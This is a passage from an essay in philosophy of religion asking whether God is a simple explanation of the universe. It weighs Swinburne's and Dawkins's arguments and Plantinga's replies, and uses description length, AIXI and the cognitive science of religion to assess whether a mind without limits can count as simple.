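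Other findings suggest that reasoning about minds takes effort. Willard and Russell-Wilks cite work by Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill, who argue that keeping track of what someone else believes uses up attention. A dinner guest who worries about what another guest thinks of her will lose track of what he is saying. The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann has found that believers have to practise before their god's mind seems real to them. When missionaries bring a God who knows everyone's thoughts to a society where people think other minds are unknowable, converts have to learn a new idea of what a mind can do.

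The experiment with payments also suggests that thinking of a robot as having a mind is not the lazy option. People with money at stake did it more, when laziness would have predicted less. This is what one would expect if it took some effort and they thought it worthwhile.

Willard and Russell-Wilks report that the link between skill at reasoning about minds and belief in gods is weak and unreliable. An early study found less belief in God among autistic people, who often have trouble reading others' mental states, but a later one found no difference. If people believed in gods because they found it easy to reason about minds, those who are best at it should believe most. So the simplicity that makes Thor an attractive explanation probably doesn't come from how easy it is to work out what he thinks. The villager can find the explanation simple as soon as he names Thor, before he tries to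 predict the next storm from it.

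## Whether a mind without a mechanism could be simple

Thor's body, parents and temper each add to his description. Some theists argue that the God of the philosophers is far simpler than Thor, and simpler than any physical starting point for the universe, because God has no body or history, knows everything and can do anything. If they are right, at least one mind is a simple explanation, and the villager's only mistake was to imagine a mind too much like his own.

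### One person without limits

In *God as the Simplest Explanation of the Universe* (2010), the philosopher Richard Swinburne argues that God is the simplest thing that could have caused the universe. Many hypotheses would lead us to expect a universe like ours, including some with several weak gods and some in which the laws of nature have no further explanation. Swinburne thinks we should choose between them by their simplicity, and he counts an explanation as simpler if it involves fewer things, fewer properties and simpler mathematics. He would prefer a law in which gravity weakens with the square of the distance to one whose exponent differs from 2 only in a distant decimal place, even if no measurement could distinguish them.

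A person has to exist for some time, have some power, hold some true beliefs and make some choices. Swinburne thinks the simplest person would do all this without limits, because any particular limit raises the question of why it is there rather than elsewhere. An essay on the Internet Infidels website quotes him as writing that "there is a neatness about zero and infinity that particular finite numbers lack", and his example is a particle, whose mass would be simpler at zero than at 0.34127 of some unit.

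Swinburne derives most of God's other properties from these. A being who can do anything must know what there is to do, so he must know the past and all necessary truths, which for Swinburne include the basic truths of morality. Perfect freedom is just the absence of irrational desires. Swinburne also thinks that believing an action is good gives a person some desire to do it, so a perfectly free being who knows what is good will do it. That leaves God with one essential property, everlasting omnipotence, and no irrational desires.

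Swinburne argues that a first particle would be less simple, because it would need a particular mass and charge to produce a universe like ours. Someone could instead suppose a particle with a basic power to produce good universes. But that particle would also need a tendency to use its power, because it would have no beliefs about what is good to motivate it.

Swinburne compares God with the particles in Newton's theory of gravity. Even the smallest particle has the power to attract every other body in the universe, and it responds to all of them, yet the theory is simple. He likens this response to God's knowledge. However, a particle moves only according to the total pull on it, and a physicist has to work out from its movement where the other bodies are. God would have to work this out as well as respond to the bodies.

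Miller (2015), in *Is theism a simple hypothesis?*, identifies the preference for infinite properties over very large finite ones as one reason for thinking theism simple. The preference is reasonable but can mislead. An infinite speed of light would have been simpler than 299,792 kilometres per second, and Kepler and Descartes believed that light arrived instantly. In 1676, Ole Rømer timed the eclipses of one of Jupiter's moons and found that light takes time to travel. Swinburne could reply that simplicity is only a guide to where to start.

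Unlimited properties can also conflict. If God already knew everything he would ever do, he could not freely choose to do something else. Swinburne therefore says that God does not know his own future free choices. Gwiazda, in *Richard Swinburne's argument to the simplicity of God via the infinite* (2009), argues that this answer creates a problem for the argument from infinity. A God who knows nearly everything does seem to have a limit, though Swinburne says that such a God knows everything an omnipotent and free person could know.

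A more serious difficulty is that Swinburne's measure of simplicity relies on human concepts. He says that belief, choice and the power to act are as accessible as any properties can be, because we know examples of them better than of almost anything else. This turns the third premise, about how people judge simplicity, into a rule for how they ought to judge it. But if familiarity makes minds seem simple whether or not they are, it can't show that they are. Langtry (2011), in *Swinburne on the Simplicity of Theism*, argues that Swinburne's account of simplicity fails, but does not conclude that theism is complex.

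### Whether a designer must be as complex as its design

The biologist Richard Dawkins argues in *The God Delusion* (2006) that a God who designed the universe would be even harder to explain than the universe. The Secular Frontier's *Atheistic Teleological Arguments, Part 5* sets out the argument in steps. Anything that designed the complex things in nature must be at least as complex as they are. God would therefore be at least that complex, and nothing outside God would explain him. But anything so complex is very unlikely to exist without an outside explanation, so God very probably doesn't exist.

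Strickland (2014), in *Who designed the designer*, complains that Dawkins is vague about why God should count as complex. Dawkins has since given a definition of complexity that amounts to description length, quoted in *Richard Dawkins on the “simplicity” of God* (2023), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True. By this measure, a centipede is simpler than a lobster because a zoologist can describe one of its middle segments and say "repeat", whereas most of a lobster's segments differ. Dawkins says God would have to know a great deal of physics and mathematics and follow the thoughts of seven billion people at once.

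Swinburne and Dawkins disagree even about electrons. Swinburne thinks it would be an enormous coincidence if billions of separate electrons all behaved alike, so he supposes that God keeps them that way. Dawkins replies that uniformity is simple. Measured in bits, Dawkins is clearly right, since a program can describe one electron and repeat it. The philosopher Quentin Smith, writing on Internet Infidels, adds that Swinburne's explanation keeps all the powers of material things and adds a vast number of divine acts to sustain them.

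Dawkins can't mean that every cause is at least as complex as its effects, because he admires the theory of evolution for explaining how complex things arise from simple ones. His claim must be about designers, who know what they are making. Description length gives a more exact version. Apart from a few bits to join the two parts,

K(universe) ≤ K(God) + K(universe | God)

If God's nature determines every detail of the universe, the last term is close to zero, and God takes at least as many bits to describe as the universe does. That may not be many, though, if the universe follows from a few kilobytes of laws. If God chooses freely, he could be simpler than what he makes, but describing his choices then takes additional bits. Swinburne accepts that many of God's choices have no single best answer. For example, he thinks it would have been equally good for Uranus to rotate in the same direction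 as the other planets. Dawkins's rule therefore holds only for a designer whose nature determines what it will make.

The Secular Frontier's *Atheistic Teleological Arguments, Part 6* (2011) quotes another of Dawkins's reasons, that creative intelligences evolve, so they arrive too late to have designed the universe. This is true of every designer anyone has observed, but a theist who thinks God never evolved has no reason to accept it as a general rule.

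### Parts, bits and necessary beings

Plantinga, in *The Dawkins Confusion* (2007), answers with a definition from an earlier book by Dawkins, in which a thing is complex if it has parts "arranged in a way that is unlikely to have arisen by chance alone". He argues that God is a spirit and has no parts, so by that definition God isn't complex. Plantinga also appeals to the classical doctrine that God is simple. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Simplicity*, this means that God is identical with his properties, rather than having them as a creature does.

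Plantinga's reply works against the earlier definition but not against the one in bits. A point on a line has no parts, yet specifying its exact position can take infinitely many digits. If a being without parts could have made many different worlds and has definite reasons for making this one, a full description of the being has to include those reasons. Even if the being is identical with its properties, they take just as long to state.

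If God is complex because he knows so much, Plantinga asks, why would that make him improbable? If everything consisted of particles, they would be unlikely to have fallen into an arrangement that knew everything. But theists deny that everything consists of particles, so Dawkins cannot assume it in an argument against them. This is a good reply to the comparison with chance arrangements. It doesn't work against someone who follows Solomonoff and gives every long hypothesis low starting odds, whatever the world would be made of if it were true.

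Plantinga adds that God, if he exists, exists necessarily, so the probability of his existence is one. But people can be unsure about necessary truths. A 300-digit number is either necessarily prime or necessarily not, yet someone who hasn't checked can sensibly give odds on which it is. Dawkins doubts whether there is a necessary being of this kind, and defining God as necessary doesn't settle that.

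In Plantinga's best example, explorers who found tractors on a distant planet would rightly conclude that intelligent beings had built them, even if the builders were more complex than the tractors. A hunter reasons the same way when he infers a campfire from smoke. Plantinga accepts that theism does not explain why there are minds at all, but says that every explanation stops somewhere, and that a materialist's stops at elementary particles.

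Pyysiäinen (2015), in *Theism Reconsidered*, objects to ending an explanation with a mind. He compares God with the miniature human that some early biologists thought was already inside each sperm. They were trying to explain how a body takes shape, but their explanation started with a body. Similarly, appealing to God cannot explain why there are minds, because God is a mind. But theists can accept this, as Plantinga does, and still use God to explain why there are stars. The dispute then depends on whether a mind or a set of physical laws is the simpler place for the explanation to end.

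### Minds that are not made of anything else

Yudkowsky, following the historian Richard Carrier, calls something supernatural if it is mental and cannot be reduced to anything non-mental. On this definition, Thor would be natural if his brain were made of ordinary cells, however strong he was. A programmer who had created our universe as a computer simulation would also be natural, because the programmer's mind would be made of matter and have a history, as Alexander notes on Astral Codex Ten. A ghost that thinks without any machinery would be supernatural, and so would God. A theory that includes an irreducible mind has to describe that mind in full.

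A common objection is that an all-knowing mind must contain at least as much information as an encyclopaedia. One reply is that a short program can print the library of all possible books, which includes every encyclopaedia. But the library also includes every false encyclopaedia, so nobody would learn anything from it without a way to pick out the true books.

Swinburne's better reply compares God's beliefs to what a person takes in by looking at a scene. Someone who looks out of a window acquires countless beliefs at once, as a single state of mind, and can later put some of them into words, such as "there is a tree outside". If God sees the whole world in this way, a theory that already describes the world needs only to add that God knows whatever is true. This greatly weakens Dawkins's point about following billions of thoughts, because a mind can contain far more than a theory has to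 assume about it.

But before creation there was no world to look at, and God had to decide what to make. He also has to be able to use what he knows. Alexander points out that an unlimited mind should at least be able to add numbers, and that any procedure for adding is at least one byte long.

Adelstein claims that a mind without limits is very simple. In Astral Codex Ten's original post on the debate, Alexander objects that removing limits means adding abilities. If removing limits made things simpler, a starship would be easier to build than a biplane, since an engineer could start with an aircraft without limits and add fewer of them. Adelstein replies that unlimited things often are simpler. For example, the theory that space is infinite is simpler than the theory that it is exactly 10 quintillion metres across.

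Both examples are fair, because the effect of removing a limit depends on how one describes the thing. A limit on the size of space is an extra number in the theory. A biplane's limits result from its engine and wings and aren't listed separately in its blueprint. Alexander thinks minds are like biplanes. He estimates that GPT-1, an early language model, is about 100 megabytes and that the much more capable GPT-5 is about 10 terabytes, and he expects an unlimited mind to be larger still.

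But that trend may not continue. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible game to the end can be short. Practical chess programs are longer because they need rules for which moves to ignore and how to judge unfinished games. They need these rules only because computers have limited time. With unlimited time, the best player could have one of the shortest programs.

### An ideal agent in one line

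The computer scientist Marcus Hutter did something similar for intelligence in general. In 2000, he defined AIXI, an ideal agent that uses Solomonoff's method to predict the results of its actions. At step k, it chooses the action

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_k + … + r_m) Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here each *a* is an action, each *e* is something the agent might observe next, each *r* is the reward that comes with that observation, and *m* is the last step the agent plans for. The programs *q* are all those that would produce the agent's past and imagined observations in response to its actions, and ℓ(*q*) is the length of *q* in bits. The calculation has three parts.

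1. AIXI finds every program that could have produced what it has observed so far, and gives shorter programs more weight.
2. It uses these programs to predict what would follow from each possible plan.
3. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward.

AIXI's formula fits on one line, yet AIXI would be far better than any human at a huge range of tasks. This supports Swinburne's case, because it shows that great intelligence doesn't require a long description and that much of the complexity of real minds may come from having to think with limited time and memory. It also counts against Alexander's inference from the sizes of language models.

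But no computer can run AIXI, for the same reason that none can run Solomonoff's full method. If description length means the length of the shortest working program, AIXI doesn't have one. Theists can reply that they never said God was a program, and propose measuring the length of a definition instead. Their opponents can then apply the same measure to their own theories. For example, Alexander mentions the physicist Max Tegmark's theory that every world mathematics can describe exists, which is also short to state and includes minds without assuming one at the start.

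AIXI also has no goal of its own. Its rewards come from outside, and the same formula would work equally well for an agent rewarded for curing diseases or for causing them. Nobody outside God rewards him, so a theory of God has to specify what he wants. Swinburne answers that God knows what is good and that this knowledge moves him to do it. This goal adds few bits to the theory if there are moral truths that any rational being would act on, but it could take a very long description if "good" means what humans value. Swinburne's case for simplicity therefore depends on a disputed theory of morality. AIXI doesn't support that theory, because it can be extremely intelligent without caring about morality.

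Theists have another reason to be wary of AIXI. The formula contains programs, sums and rewards, but nothing irreducibly mental, and nothing in it suggests that AIXI would have experiences. If God's mind had a definition like this, it would be simple because it could be described in non-mental terms. That would be a problem for Adelstein, whose case depends on minds being irreducible.

### How much God would have to save

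Adding God to a description of the universe could still shorten it overall if that made the rest easier to specify. In an example Plantinga quotes from the physicist and theologian John Polkinghorne, the expansion of the very early universe and the pull of gravity had to balance to within about one part in 10^60 for life to be possible later. If all values of the balance had been equally likely, specifying a suitable one would take log₂(10^60), or about 199 bits. If God would certainly have chosen a suitable value, assuming him would save those bits, so on this evidence alone the total description would be shorter if God took fewer than 199 bits to describe.

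"Mind without limits" has 19 characters, or 152 bits at eight bits each. In a language that already has minds built in, God would therefore be worth assuming to save 199 bits. In a plain language, 199 bits is very little. Chaitin's program that reads a message with every bit doubled already takes 140, and a definition of AIXI would probably need more than 199 even without a goal. Theists can point to other physical constants that seem to be right for life, which would save more bits. Their opponents can reply that there may be many universes with different constants, or that another physical process produced the balance. Many cosmologists think a brief period of extremely fast expansion did so.

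Adelstein also has an argument for people who aren't sure which measure of simplicity is right. He thinks there is at least a 1 per cent chance that some account of God's simplicity succeeds, and that if one does, God has at least a 1 per cent chance of existing before we consider the evidence. God's starting probability is therefore at least one in ten thousand, a penalty of only about 13 bits. Even strong evidence that minds are complex in a plain language could not raise the penalty above this for someone who still gave the other languages that much weight.

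Alexander objects that the same argument could be made for perfectly simple gremlins that hold physics together. The objection is a good one, because probabilities can't add up to more than one, so we can't give a 1 per cent chance to every language in which someone's favourite explanation is short. Adelstein needs a reason to favour languages with minds built in over languages with gremlins built in. One reason is that people know minds exist, but the minds they know about depend on brains.

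### If the idea would feel simple anyway

People may find God a simple explanation of the universe before they have heard of description length. As with Thor, this feeling is not evidence either way if people would be about equally likely to have it whether or not a mind made the world. That would be true if God seems simple only because people are familiar with agents and can't see how minds work, since both would be true of people who live together in either case.

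A theist can suggest that God wanted people to find him easily and gave them minds suited to doing so. That could raise P(F | M) to nearly one. But if social animals like us would have a 90 per cent chance of feeling the same way without God, the ratio of the probability with God to the probability without him can't be higher than 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11. Someone who thought God's existence 10 per cent likely would raise that only to about 11 per cent.

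Critics often say that such arguments commit the genetic fallacy. An argument from the belief's origin to its falsehood would, but the calculation only removes one reason for the belief. Swinburne's belief in God rests partly on other arguments, so a psychologist can't refute it by explaining why a mind seems simple. That explanation does weaken his appeal to our familiarity with belief and choice.

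### Two ways to explain belief away

*Two Types of “Explaining Away” Arguments in the Cognitive Science of Religion* (Van Eyghen, 2016) distinguishes arguments that psychology contradicts religious belief from arguments that it makes gods unnecessary. John Wilkins and Paul Griffiths make an argument of the first type. They hold that evolution shaped the psychological mechanisms behind religious belief for survival, and that we should not expect those mechanisms to produce true beliefs about gods.

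Barrett, who named HADD, thinks psychology is compatible with belief in God. He and Ian Church argue that a God who designed the cosmos could have tuned human minds appropriately. He and Kelly James Clark argue that God may have given people a faculty that produces belief in him. Van Eyghen thinks replies like these make it hard to show that the psychology contradicts belief in God. He seems to be right, since natural causes could produce a true belief. But Barrett's point only shows that the psychology is possible if God exists. To make it evidence for God, he would have to show that people would be much less likely to have such minds if God didn't exist.

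Van Eyghen finds the second type of argument more promising. Its premises are that the best explanation of why people believe in gods doesn't involve any gods, and that it is irrational to believe in things that explain nothing. In one version, the explanation is a bias, such as HADD. In another, it is that religious belief helps people survive, perhaps because people who think a god is watching them cooperate better. Even if either version succeeds, it shows only that belief in God is not rational, not that God doesn't exist.

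Even this conclusion is too strong if the argument covers only why people believe. A patient's anxious temperament may fully explain her fear of cancer, but a scan could still find a tumour. Likewise, God could be unnecessary for explaining religious belief but necessary for explaining the universe. Van Eyghen replies that few believers rely on arguments about the universe, and that people may find such arguments convincing because of the same intuitions. That may be true of most believers, but it doesn't show that the arguments are bad.

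Plantinga and the psychologist Jonathan Jong suggest that God might be the deeper cause of the psychology. Van Eyghen objects that this adds a new kind of thing to an explanation that was already sufficient. But if Swinburne had good independent reasons for believing in God, he could give God a part in human psychology without adding a new kind of thing to the world. God would be an addition only for someone without such reasons.

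Van Eyghen admits that the psychological theories he discusses do not yet have enough evidence. The failed searches for HADD support his caution about using that bias to explain belief. Those failures don't affect the calculation about F, which assumes only that people would find minds familiar whether or not a mind had made the world.
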